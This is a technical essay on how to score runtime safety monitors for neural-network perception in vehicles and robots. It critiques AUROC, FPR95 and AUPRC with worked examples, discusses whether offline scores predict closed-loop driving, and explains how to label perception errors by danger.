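# Evaluating runtime perception monitors beyond AUROC

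## What a perception monitor does and how it is usually scored

A runtime perception monitor checks during operation whether the output of a robot's or vehicle's perception software is trustworthy, and raises an alarm if it is not. Perception software turns raw sensor signals into a description of the surroundings, such as a pedestrian eight metres ahead or a free lane on the left. In many current machines, a deep neural network does this. The network can miss the pedestrian and still produce output that looks normal, so nothing in that output would cause later components to slow the vehicle. The monitor is meant to catch such failures early enough for the machine to switch to a more cautious behaviour, called the fallback.

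Safety monitors are older than neural networks in cars. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists earlier names for them, such as "safety kernel" and "safety bag", and gives a simple example. A factory robot must not hit a person, so its monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance that a laser measures to the nearest obstacle. Camera pixels need far more interpretation than a laser reading, and interpreting them is the neural network's job. A monitor for such a network therefore has no equally simple rule to check, and usually relies on statistical patterns learned from data.

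### One frame, from the camera to the brakes

A frame is one camera image or one sweep of a laser scanner, together with the perception system's output for it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) divide an autonomous machine's work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. A frame passes through all four stages. The camera records the image, and the perception network turns it into a list of objects and positions. The planner then predicts how the scene will develop and picks a course, which low-level controllers turn into steering and braking. The process repeats for every frame, for example ten times a second.

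The monitor runs alongside the network without changing it. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, sort monitors by whether they check the network's input, internal layers or output. Input monitors can detect that an image is much darker than anything in the training set. Internal monitors compare the values in the network's layers with the ranges seen during training. Output monitors look for problems such as an object that repeatedly appears and disappears between frames. Most monitors give each frame a single alarm score, with higher scores meaning more suspicious, and flag every frame that scores at or above a threshold.

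Researchers have paid much less attention to what happens after a monitor raises a flag, and most of the studies that Ferreira and colleagues reviewed stop at that point. Where there is a fallback, it is typically a switch to a simpler controller that doesn't use the suspect network, a handover to a human driver, or emergency braking. None of these is safe in every situation. A driver may not have enough time to take over, and stopping on a motorway is also dangerous. In practice, developers seem to rely on people. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a survey with 34 respondents, the most common way of handling a violation was to notify a human operator (30%), ahead of handing over control (20%) and autonomous action (16%).

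### Three different questions

Perception can fail in at least three senses. The machine may be outside its permitted operating conditions, the input may be unlike the training data, or the prediction for the current frame may be wrong. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the system was designed for. A rare European sign with only a handful of training images is inside those conditions but poorly covered by the data. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that was in the training data.

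In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for each of the three questions and placed them around a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

- The operational design domain (ODD) monitor ignores the image. It takes the aircraft's position and attitude from other instruments and rejects frames from outside a defined landing cone, which extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway.
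- The out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor computes four properties of the image, namely brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and rejects the frame if any of them is extreme by the standard of the training images.
- The out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor runs after the network. It compares values from the layer just before the output with those recorded when the network was right.

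The runway detector made an error on about 20% of 2,212 ordinary test images. Each monitor alone caught roughly a fifth of these errors, and the three together caught nearly half, so they largely caught different errors. Dario and colleagues express this as Safety Gain, the share of all images on which the detector errs and the monitor rejects the result. But the monitors also rejected images that the detector had handled correctly, and these made up 31% of the set.

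Whether an image is unlike the training data and whether the prediction on it is wrong had the most different answers on images to which the researchers had added mild random noise. The detector still got 68% of these images right, but the OOD monitor rejected nearly all of them. It was correct that the images were unlike the training data, which had no such noise, but it was about as useful for finding wrong predictions as a monitor that rejects everything. The OMS monitor had the opposite problem, catching only about an eighth of the errors on the same images.

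So a monitor's score depends on what the test labels mark, such as unusual inputs or wrong predictions. Ferreira and colleagues point out that switching between these requires only relabelling the test frames, not collecting new data. They argue for labelling wrong predictions, because some unusual inputs are safe and some familiar ones are dangerous. This seems right for a monitor that triggers a fallback. If a vehicle brakes whenever a scene is unfamiliar, it will often brake when its perception is correct and fail to brake when it misperceives a familiar scene.

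### Faults, alarms and an example vehicle

Perception always has some error, so a perception fault is a period in which the error exceeds what the rest of the system can tolerate. Placing a pedestrian ten centimetres too far to the left is probably not a fault, but missing a pedestrian for two seconds may well be. An alarm is one continuous period in which the monitor signals a fault, and it counts once however many frames it lasts. It is a false alarm if there is no perception fault when the monitor raises it. A mission is one complete trip or task, and exposure is the amount of operation over which events are counted, in hours, miles or missions.

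An imaginary vehicle illustrates these terms. It drives at a steady speed, its fallback is to brake to a stop, and it has the following properties.

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Speed | 15 m/s (54 km/h) |
| Frame rate | 10 per second, one every 1.5 m |
| Exposure | 100 hours, or 3.6 million frames |
| Dangerous perception faults in that time | one, lasting 20 seconds (200 frames) |
| Faulty frames that the monitor flags | 188 of 200 (94%); it misses the first 1.2 seconds |
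| Sound frames that the monitor wrongly flags | 1% |

All of these numbers are made up for illustration and chosen mainly to keep the arithmetic easy.

### From scores to AUROC

The last two rows of the table show the two basic measures of any yes-or-no detector. The true positive rate, or recall, is the fraction of faulty frames that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the fraction of sound frames that it flags. The example monitor has a true positive rate of 0.94 and a false positive rate of 0.01.

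Both rates depend on the threshold. Lowering it makes the monitor flag more frames of both kinds, so both rates usually rise and neither can fall. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds, and AUROC is the area under that curve.

A handful of scores is enough to compute it by hand. Suppose that a monitor gives three faulty frames the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and five sound frames the scores 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Lowering the threshold step by step gives this:

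| Threshold | Faulty frames flagged | Sound frames flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 |

The curve rises in steps, so the area under it is the sum of three rectangles, 0.2 × 0.33 + 0.2 × 0.67 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8.

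A quicker way to compute AUROC is to pair every faulty frame with every sound one, which makes 3 × 5 = 15 pairs, and count the pairs in which the faulty frame has the higher score. A tie counts as half. The faulty frame at 0.9 scores higher than all five sound frames, the one at 0.7 higher than four, and the one at 0.4 higher than three. The total is 12 of 15, which is again 0.8. AUROC is thus the chance that a random faulty frame gets a higher alarm score than a random sound one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and a monitor that assigns scores at random has 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score in the example would leave the AUROC at 0.8.

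A monitor in a vehicle has to run at a specific threshold, so papers often also report the false positive rate at 95% detection, written FPR95 or FPR@95. This is the share of sound frames that the monitor flags when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of the faulty ones. The example has only three faulty frames, so the monitor must catch all three to reach 95%. That requires a threshold of 0.4, which gives an FPR95 of 40%.

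Papers define FPR95 in different ways. *DriveOSS* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unknown objects in laser scans of traffic, treats the unknown objects as the positive class, which matches the definition just given. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats normal inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of abnormal inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the normal ones. On the eight scores above, accepting all five sound frames means flagging nothing below 0.9. The detector then accepts two of the three faulty frames, which gives an FPR95 of 67% instead of the 40% under the first definition. AUROC is the same under both definitions, but anyone who compares FPR95 across papers has to check the definition in each.

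Only one point on the ROC curve of the example vehicle's monitor is known, (0.01, 0.94). Because an ROC curve never falls, the AUROC must be between 0.931 and 0.999. If the monitor outputs only flag or no flag, the curve is made of straight lines from that point to (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the AUROC is 0.965.

### What papers on monitors report now

An AUROC of 0.965 can be very good by the standard of current research, depending on the task. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) addresses a hard task, which is to detect from inside a laser-based object detector that the detector has missed something. It calls a frame faulty if the detector misses at least one road user in a corridor that reaches 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. Its monitor reads summary statistics from the detector's internal layers over several frames in a row, whereas earlier monitors for such detectors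 used one frame at a time. AUROC, the paper's primary measure for ranking methods, rose from 0.686 with a single frame to 0.704 with several, which means the better monitor ranks a faulty frame above a sound one about seven times in ten. The false positive rate at 95% detection fell from 0.818 to 0.759, so a monitor set to catch 95% of the faulty frames would still flag about three quarters of the sound ones.

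In the same experiments, the obvious approach of using the detector's own low confidence as the alarm score gave an AUROC of 0.436, below the 0.5 expected from random scores. Yatbaz and colleagues suspect this is because frames with a missed object tend to be crowded, and a crowded frame is likely to contain at least one other object that the detector is very confident about.

Other papers use similar measures. *DriveOSS* reports AUROC, FPR95 and average precision. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are faulty, and average precision summarises it over all thresholds. In the example with eight scores, it is the mean of 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, or 0.76. According to *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026), average precision and FPR95 are the primary measures in three standard driving benchmarks, LostAndFound, Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan. These benchmarks score only the pixels on the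 road and pavement, so they leave out false detections in the sky or trees that would set off false alarms in a vehicle processing the full image. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) calls AUROC one of three commonly adopted measures. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) also calls it widely used, and says most studies use static datasets and ignore how scenes change over time.

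*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for detecting unknown objects, questions whether AUROC and FPR95 are sufficient for safety-critical use. Hodge and colleagues argue that having few missed detections can matter more than a high AUROC.

In railway anomaly detection, a neighbouring field, studies report plain accuracy more often than AUROC. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026), a survey, counted the measures in 68 studies and found accuracy in 42 and AUROC in 18. Only 7 reported computation time, and 2 weighted errors by how serious they were.

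In research on robot arms and other learned robot behaviour, the monitor predicts that the robot is about to fail at its task, and the natural unit of evaluation is a whole attempt at that task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a true positive if the monitor gives a warning at any point in an attempt that fails, and also records when the first warning occurs. *ReAP* (2026) uses a form of accuracy that gives more credit to earlier warnings as its primary measure. The headline measures of the driving benchmarks don't account for when a warning occurs.

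## Why scores computed frame by frame mislead

AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks faulty frames above fault-free ones. But a vehicle runs its monitor at one threshold, on a stream of frames in which faults are rare and neighbouring frames look alike. Two monitors with the same AUROC can therefore perform very differently on the road, and a monitor with a lower AUROC may be the better choice.

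### Equal areas, different monitors

Take two imaginary monitors, A and B. Monitor A gives 60% of the faulty frames a higher score than any sound frame, but scores the other 40% no differently from sound frames. Its ROC curve jumps to a true positive rate of 0.6 at zero false positives and then runs straight to (1, 1). Monitor B scores every faulty frame above 60% of the sound frames, but mixes the faulty frames at random with the other 40%. Its curve runs straight from (0, 0) to (0.4, 1) and then stays flat. The areas are equal:

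- A: 0.6 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.8
- B: 0.4 × ½ + 0.6 = 0.8

| False positive rate | Faulty frames A detects | Faulty frames B detects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 60.4% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 64% | 25% |
| 28.6% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| 38% | 75.2% | 95% |
| 87.5% | 95% | 100% |

The example vehicle processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a false positive rate of 0.1% means about 36 wrongly flagged frames an hour. Monitor B's true positive rate only matches A's at a false positive rate of 28.6%, or more than 10,000 wrongly flagged frames an hour. A vehicle that brakes on flags could never operate at that rate, yet the false positive rates above it make up 71% of the horizontal axis and count fully towards the AUROC.

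FPR95 misleads more than AUROC in this case. It is 38% for B and 87.5% for A, so it ranks B well ahead, although B is close to useless at any false positive rate a vehicle could tolerate.

One remedy is to compute the area only up to the highest tolerable false positive rate, which gives a partial AUROC. Averaged over false positive rates up to 1%, monitor A detects 60.2% of the faulty frames and monitor B detects 1.25%. However, someone has to choose the limit, and much of AUROC's appeal was that it didn't require one.

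### How far apart the scores lie

AUROC also does not measure the distance between scores. Suppose one monitor gives every fault-free frame 0.50 and every faulty frame 0.51, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both have an AUROC of 1. If dusk then raises all scores by 0.02, the first monitor flags every frame at its threshold of 0.505, while the second still flags only the faulty frames at its threshold of 0.5.

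*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) proposes the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), a measure that penalises such narrow gaps. AUTC requires scores between 0 and 1. It averages the areas under two curves, which show the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the share of faulty frames that the monitor misses) at every threshold in that range. It is 0 for a monitor that gives all sound frames 0 and all faulty frames 1, and 0.5 for random scores.

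There is a simpler way to see what AUTC measures. The area under the false positive curve equals the mean score of the sound frames, and the area under the false negative curve equals one minus the mean score of the faulty frames. So

AUTC = ½ × (1 − (mean faulty score − mean sound score)).

In the earlier example with eight scores, the faulty frames average 0.667 and the sound frames 0.38, which gives an AUTC of 0.36. Halving every score worsens AUTC to 0.43, yet if we also halve the threshold, the monitor flags the same frames as before. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list this sensitivity to rescaling among AUTC's limits. They also note that AUTC weights misses and false positives equally, and that pushing all scores towards 0 or 1 conflicts with using them as calibrated probabilities.

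Their experiment with two published detectors, ODIN and SNGP, shows why the threshold matters and why AUTC isn't enough on its own. Both detectors work with networks trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and have to detect pictures from other collections. For the last column below, each detector's threshold is set so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of the CIFAR10 pictures.

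| Unfamiliar pictures | Detector | AUROC | AUTC (lower is better) | Unfamiliar pictures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (varied objects) | ODIN | 99.1% | 33.6% | 4.3% |
| | SNGP | 97.4% | 26.4% | 14.1% |
| LSUN (scenes) | ODIN | 97.9% | 35.2% | 11.4% |
| | SNGP | 99.1% | 16.1% | 5.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ODIN | 89.9% | 40.4% | 50.9% |
| | SNGP | 99.1% | 18.3% | 5.0% |

With the same threshold, ODIN misses 4% of one collection and half of another. Benchmarking with a new threshold for each collection hides most of this difference. For house numbers, ODIN's two error rates are both 18.5% at the threshold where they are equal. On the road, nobody knows which kind of unfamiliar input will come next, so Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend fixing one threshold in advance, using data kept out of the final test.

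AUTC ranks SNGP above ODIN on all three collections. On Tiny ImageNet, however, SNGP missed more than three times as many pictures as ODIN, and AUROC ranked the two correctly. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues leave to future research whether wide separation makes a monitor more robust in new conditions. A more direct way to test a threshold is to choose it under one set of conditions and measure both error rates under another.

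### Rare faults

Each axis of an ROC curve is a rate within one class. The curve is therefore the same whether faulty frames make up half of the data or, as for the example vehicle, one frame in 18,000. In 100 hours that vehicle's monitor flags 188 faulty frames and 1% of the 3,599,800 sound ones, which is 35,998. Its precision is

188 / (188 + 35,998) = 0.52%,

so only about one flagged frame in 190 is faulty. On a balanced test set with 200 frames of each kind, the same monitor would flag 188 faulty frames and 2 sound ones, for a precision of 99%. For half of the flagged frames to be faulty on the road, the false positive rate would have to fall from one frame in 100 to about one in 19,000. An AUROC of 0.965 gives no hint of this.

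Many researchers therefore prefer the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), of which average precision is an estimate, whenever the positive class is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found 424 papers that make this claim. Of these, 167 cite nothing for it, and another 135 cite only works that don't make it. McDermott and colleagues argue that the claim is wrong as a general rule, and their argument rests on writing the two areas in a similar form. Let t run over the scores of the faulty frames. Then

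- AUROC = 1 − the mean of FPR(t)
- AUPRC = 1 − (share of frames that are sound) × the mean of FPR(t) / (share of all frames flagged at t)

In the example with eight scores, the false positive rates at the scores of the three faulty frames are 0, 0.2 and 0.4. AUROC is 1 minus their average, or 0.8. AUPRC divides each rate by the share of all frames flagged at that threshold (1/8, 3/8 and 5/8) and multiplies the average by the share of frames without a fault (5/8), which gives 1 − 5/8 × (0 + 0.53 + 0.64)/3 = 0.76. Of these two changes, only the division depends on the monitor. Because of it, a false positive among the highest scores lowers AUPRC more than one further down.

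In two neighbouring pairs among the eight scores, a sound frame ranks above a faulty one. The upper pair scores 0.8 and 0.7, and the lower pair 0.5 and 0.4. Swapping either pair alone raises AUROC from 0.80 to 0.87. Swapping the upper pair raises average precision from 0.76 to 0.87, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.81.

So the choice depends on which mistakes matter most, not just on rarity. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC where misses are the main concern, as in cancer screening, and AUPRC where false positives matter much more. Both mistakes are serious for a monitor that triggers braking. But it can only run at very low false positive rates, so its threshold has to sit among the highest scores, which AUPRC emphasises.

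AUPRC does separate monitors A and B if the test data contain a realistic share of faulty frames. With one faulty frame in 18,000, it is 0.60 for A and about 0.0001 for B. With equal numbers of faulty and sound frames, it is 0.86 and 0.71, which makes B look reasonably good. An AUPRC from a test set full of faults therefore can't be used as an estimate of AUPRC on the road, and AUPRCs from test sets with different shares of faults aren't comparable.

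McDermott and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the correction that raises AUPRC most will be in the group where positives are more common. In a simulation with positives at 5% in one group and 1% in the other, selecting for AUPRC favoured the first group, and in one version the second group's AUROC fell. Their concern is fairness between groups of people, but for a perception monitor the groups could be driving conditions. If faults are common in heavy rain and rare on clear days, selecting monitors by AUPRC may mostly reward improvements in the rain.

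### Unfamiliar inputs instead of wrong predictions

All of these measures also depend on which frames the test labels as positive. In Dario and colleagues' runway experiment, the monitor for unfamiliar images rejected many images that the detector had handled correctly. That could be a weakness of one simple monitor. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a perfect monitor would do better.

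The study simulated a flawless detector of unfamiliar images by using a benchmark's existing labels as the detector's output. It then counted how many of the classifier's errors this detector would catch, for two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets showed new categories, some were ordinary test images with added brightness, blur or coarse pixels, and some held adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the network fail. For new categories, the detector's median recall of errors was below 93%. It was lower still for the other two kinds, where the detector also rejected many correct predictions.

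The figure for new categories probably overstates the share of errors the detector would catch in driving, because benchmarks contain so many unfamiliar images. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of 10,000 familiar images and all of 10,000 images from new categories. A flawless detector of unfamiliar images catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. With only 100 images from new categories, it catches 100 of 600, or 17%. Most driving is through familiar scenes, so the second mix seems closer to what a vehicle encounters.

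The label "unfamiliar" is also vague. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR10 test images step by step, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%, but these accuracies don't show at which step the images became unfamiliar. The choice of label also changed how monitors compared. Across all 54 combinations of network and image set, Outside-the-Box had clearly the highest recall of six monitors for errors, but not for unfamiliar images.

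Guérin and colleagues object to unfamiliarity as a goal, while Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most detectors don't even measure it. One large family of detectors measures how far the values in a network's internal layers are from those seen in training, but a network learns only what it needs to separate its own categories. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. It had learned nothing that separates dogs from cats, and the distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

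Another family of scores uses the network's uncertainty about which label to assign. This uncertainty is high for a familiar photograph with several objects in it, and can be low for something entirely new. When Li and colleagues compared familiar photographs that fit several labels with unfamiliar ones, AUROC was only about 0.6, and it improved slowly with model size. Even for the largest model they tested, a classifier trained on the network's internal values, with examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, still had an error of over 5% on a hard benchmark.

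The part of this criticism about uncertainty matters less for a monitor that should catch wrong predictions. If a network's output is uncertain for a crowded photograph, the predicted label may well be wrong, so a flag is reasonable even though the photograph resembles the training data. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) supports this view. It compares methods from several separate research fields by how well they detect a classifier's actual errors on ordinary and shifted images. One of the simplest methods, which scores each prediction by the highest probability the classifier assigns to any label, performed best overall.

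That result doesn't hold for every perception task. Yatbaz and colleagues found that low confidence predicted missed objects in laser scans worse than chance. A classifier always gives an answer and a confidence in that answer, but a missed pedestrian has no detection box and therefore no confidence value.

Jaeger and colleagues also describe a problem with scoring monitors against actual errors. Some monitoring methods change how the classifier is trained, and so change which predictions are wrong. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors and its monitor has an AUROC of 0.8. If a new training method adds another 100 errors, all with higher alarm scores than any correct prediction, the AUROC rises to 0.9 even though the classifier errs twice as often. Comparisons of such methods should therefore report the classifier's accuracy as well as the AUROC, or use a measure that combines the two, such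 as the area under the risk–coverage curve.

### Frames that resemble each other

Counting frames also makes the evidence look larger than it is. The example monitor flags 188 of 200 faulty frames. If these were independent trials, the detection rate would be 94%, give or take about 3 percentage points. But all 200 frames come from one 20-second fault, perhaps with the same pedestrian in the same light, so the test shows only that the monitor eventually detected the one fault it was tested on.

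A dataset of camera frames can be large but contain many similar images. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, recorded three cameras at ten frames a second, or 108,000 images an hour. When Dario and colleagues trained their runway detector, images of the same runway were too similar to divide at random between training and validation, so they kept each runway's images together, with 22 runways for training and 5 for validation.

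The same similarity affects the test results. Their 2,212 ordinary test images show 79 runways, about 28 images each. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates the equivalent number of independent images as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of images, m is the number per runway, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same runway. If ρ were 0.5, which is only a guess, the set would be equivalent to 2,212 / 14.5, or about 150 independent images. The margin of error around the detector's 20% error rate would then be about ±6 percentage points instead of ±2.

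Frame-by-frame scores also ignore the order of frames. Shuffling all 3.6 million frames of the example vehicle would not change AUROC, AUPRC or FPR95. A monitor that misses the first 12 frames of a fault gets the same detection rate as one that misses 12 frames scattered through it, but with the first monitor the vehicle travels 18 metres before any flag. Codevilla and colleagues make a similar point about steering. Random errors that change from frame to frame make a car wobble slightly, while an error that stays in one direction for long enough leads to a crash.

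### Do offline scores predict driving?

Researchers have compared offline scores with results from closed-loop tests, in which a system's output moves the vehicle and so changes what its sensors record next. They tested systems that steer, plan or detect objects, not monitors, but their studies are still the closest evidence on how far to trust a score computed from recorded frames.

Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 driving models and compared their steering errors on recorded images with how often each reached its goal in CARLA, a driving simulator. Two models had similar average errors, but one crashed in every trial while the other completed most of them. The first model crashed because it made brief, large steering errors in turns, which hardly affected its average.

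*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses published results for newer planners to compare a simple offline measure, the distance between the planned and recorded paths, with scores on the NAVSIM benchmark. NAVSIM also uses recorded traffic, but it scores each plan on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress along the route.

| Study | Offline measure | Correlation with driving result (sign ignored) |
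|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | Squared steering error, front camera | 0.39 |
| | Absolute steering error, front camera | 0.61 |
| | Squared steering error, three cameras | 0.77 |
| Wang and colleagues | Distance from recorded path (7 planners) | 0.36 |
| | NAVSIM collision score (8 planners) | 0.45 |
| | NAVSIM progress score (8 planners) | 0.83 |
| | NAVSIM total score (8 planners) | 0.90 |

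The two studies use different kinds of correlation, so their correlations can be compared only within each study. In both, the choice of offline measure or test data made a large difference to the correlation. The side cameras helped Codevilla and colleagues because they show the road from roughly the view of a car that has drifted off course. Recordings of good driving contain few such views, but a car that makes mistakes will encounter many.

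The samples in the newer study are so small that leaving out one planner, SafeDrive, would raise the correlation from 0.45 to about 0.67. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came only fifth of eight in driving. Wang and colleagues attribute its lower driving rank to penalties for slow driving, but this is doubtful because, by their own description, the test protocol behind these results counts slow driving separately from the driving score.

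Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested driving models on longer and more complex simulated routes than Codevilla and colleagues used, and found even weaker correlations between offline scores and driving performance than earlier studies had. They attribute this partly to recorded driving being nearly all uneventful, so that averages barely reflect the rare moments that matter. Giving more weight to errors on inputs where the model was uncertain improved the correlation by over 13%, and by more in tests with a small remote-controlled car. *iPad* (2025) compares 20 versions of the driving system of the same name, saved during training. Versions with better offline collision scores tended to drive worse in simulation, possibly because the recorded traffic could not react to the car.

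The most encouraging result, and the one closest to perception, comes from *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), which tested 16 object detectors in the same driving system in CARLA. Average precision, a standard offline measure for detectors, correlated highly with driving performance. A variant designed for driving correlated even more strongly, but measures based on how detection errors change the planner's output correlated significantly less. A measure that looks closer to the driving task may therefore predict driving performance less well, so it also has to be tested against that performance.

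*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, treats offline scores as indirect evidence and recommends pairing at least one of them with a closed-loop test in which other traffic reacts. The same advice seems sensible for monitors, perhaps even more so, because when a monitor makes a vehicle brake, all later frames differ from those in the recording.

### Where AUROC is still useful

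AUROC is still useful because it takes only one pass over a labelled recording, with no simulator or vehicle. It also needs no threshold, which helps early on, before anyone has decided what the fallback will be or how many false alarms are tolerable. McDermott and colleagues recommend it for this situation, because without knowing how serious each kind of error is, there is no reason to value one correction above another. The expected score also doesn't depend on the share of faulty frames, which is an advantage here because researchers can deliberately collect extra faults without changing it.

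AUROC also works well for comparing two monitors when one's ROC curve lies above the other's everywhere, because that monitor detects more faulty frames at every false positive rate and has the larger area. AUROC can mislead when the curves cross, as those of monitors A and B do.

A developer with twenty candidate scoring methods could reasonably use AUROC to discard the ones near 0.5, as long as the labels mark wrong predictions and each drive stays entirely within one split of the data. Small differences in AUROC among the remaining methods mean little, so the developer should plot their ROC curves and compare them at false positive rates the vehicle could tolerate, which are far below 1% for the example vehicle.

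## Deciding which perception errors count as dangerous

Labelling wrong predictions instead of unfamiliar inputs brings a test closer to a monitor's purpose, but it still treats all wrong predictions alike, as do ordinary detection scores. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detector that misses a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane and one that misses a car 10 metres straight ahead. Both misses lower recall by the same amount. A monitor can therefore get the same score whether it catches only harmless misses or only dangerous ones.

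### From a hazard analysis to labels

In a hazard analysis, engineers list the ways the vehicle could hurt someone, such as driving into a stopped car. For each one, they ask which perception errors could cause it, at what distance and speed, and how long the error would have to last. The result is a rule that a program can apply to recorded data. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a method for building safety arguments about perception, calls such a rule a "misperception pattern". One of its patterns is a missed object within 20 metres of the vehicle. Its safety argument covers only hazardous misperceptions, because benign ones may make the vehicle drive worse but don't endanger anyone.

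Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, analyze the case of a stopped car ahead. Their detector feeds a tracker, which keeps objects for a short time after the detector misses them. The tracker drops the car after nine missed frames in a row, and five more missed frames lead to a crash. A label based closely on this analysis would mark runs of 14 missed frames, or 1.4 seconds at ten frames per second.

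The label Salvi and colleagues actually use is simpler and marks any single image in which the detector misses a car in the region ahead. For their safety argument, they multiply the miss rate of 23% per image by the chance of meeting a stopped car, assuming one every 500 metres at 40 km/h. They also assume that every miss ends in a crash. This gives 0.00051 crashes per frame, or about one every three minutes. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the probability of 14 in a row would be about one in a billion. The true risk is somewhere between these extremes and depends on how long misses last, which can't be determined from single images.

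Distance and speed enter through the braking that the vehicle needs once it finally detects the object. For a stationary object, the formula that Kaul and colleagues use reduces to

braking needed = v² / (2 × (R − v × t)),

where v is the vehicle's speed, R the distance to the object and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. They class a miss as safe below 2 m/s², moderate up to 4, critical up to 6 and imminent above that. Suppose the example vehicle, at 15 m/s, should have detected a stopped car at 50 metres:

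| Frames missed | Distance left | Braking needed | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 m | 2.5 m/s² | moderate |
| 10 | 35 m | 3.7 m/s² | moderate |
| 15 | 27.5 m | 4.9 m/s² | critical |
| 20 | 20 m | 7.3 m/s² | imminent |
| 23 | 15.5 m | 10.2 m/s² | more than the brakes can deliver |

At half the speed, a car 20 metres away would need only 1.6 m/s², so the same miss would be safe.

Kaul and colleagues score each missed object by the hardest braking it would require at any moment. They score each phantom, an object the detector reports that isn't there, by the average braking it would cause multiplied by how long it lasts. They applied these scores to three detection systems on two large driving datasets, and 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds for "critical". The scores also changed how the systems compared. AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint (36,239 against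 40,172), but its phantoms lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more braking in total.

The worst phantom has a score of 200 m/s, a loss of speed that is impossible for a car. The calculation uses recorded driving, in which the vehicle never slows for the phantom, so the required loss of speed keeps adding up. The filter that decides which objects the vehicle could hit matters even more. It considers how vehicles can move but ignores lanes, and about 90% of the "critical" missed cars on one dataset were off the vehicle's path. A stricter filter, which predicts a single course for each vehicle, reduced the number of critical or imminent misses on that dataset from 2,946 to 47. But it can overlook collisions that a later manoeuvre would cause, so the right number is unclear. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their scores to find errors worth a closer look, and advise against using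 them to certify a vehicle.

Two other measures weight errors by danger. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) counts only visible objects that matter for the planned motion, and *EPSM* (2025) combines the risks from wrongly detected objects and wrongly detected lanes.

### Comparing plans

Instead of writing rules about distance and speed, a tester can let a planner show which errors matter. Planner-aware measures follow roughly the same steps:

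1. Take a recorded scene with correct labels for all objects, and run the planner on those labels.
2. Replace the labels with the detector's output. To study one kind of error, delete a single car or add a ghost car instead.
3. Run the planner again.
4. Compare the two results and turn the difference into a score.

The measures differ mainly in the last step. The planning KL-divergence (PKL), which Philion and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses a neural planner that predicts probabilities for where the automated vehicle will be over the next few seconds. The planner runs once with the objects that are actually present and once with the objects the perception system detected. PKL uses KL divergence, a standard measure, to calculate how far the two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero if the perception error leaves the probabilities unchanged.

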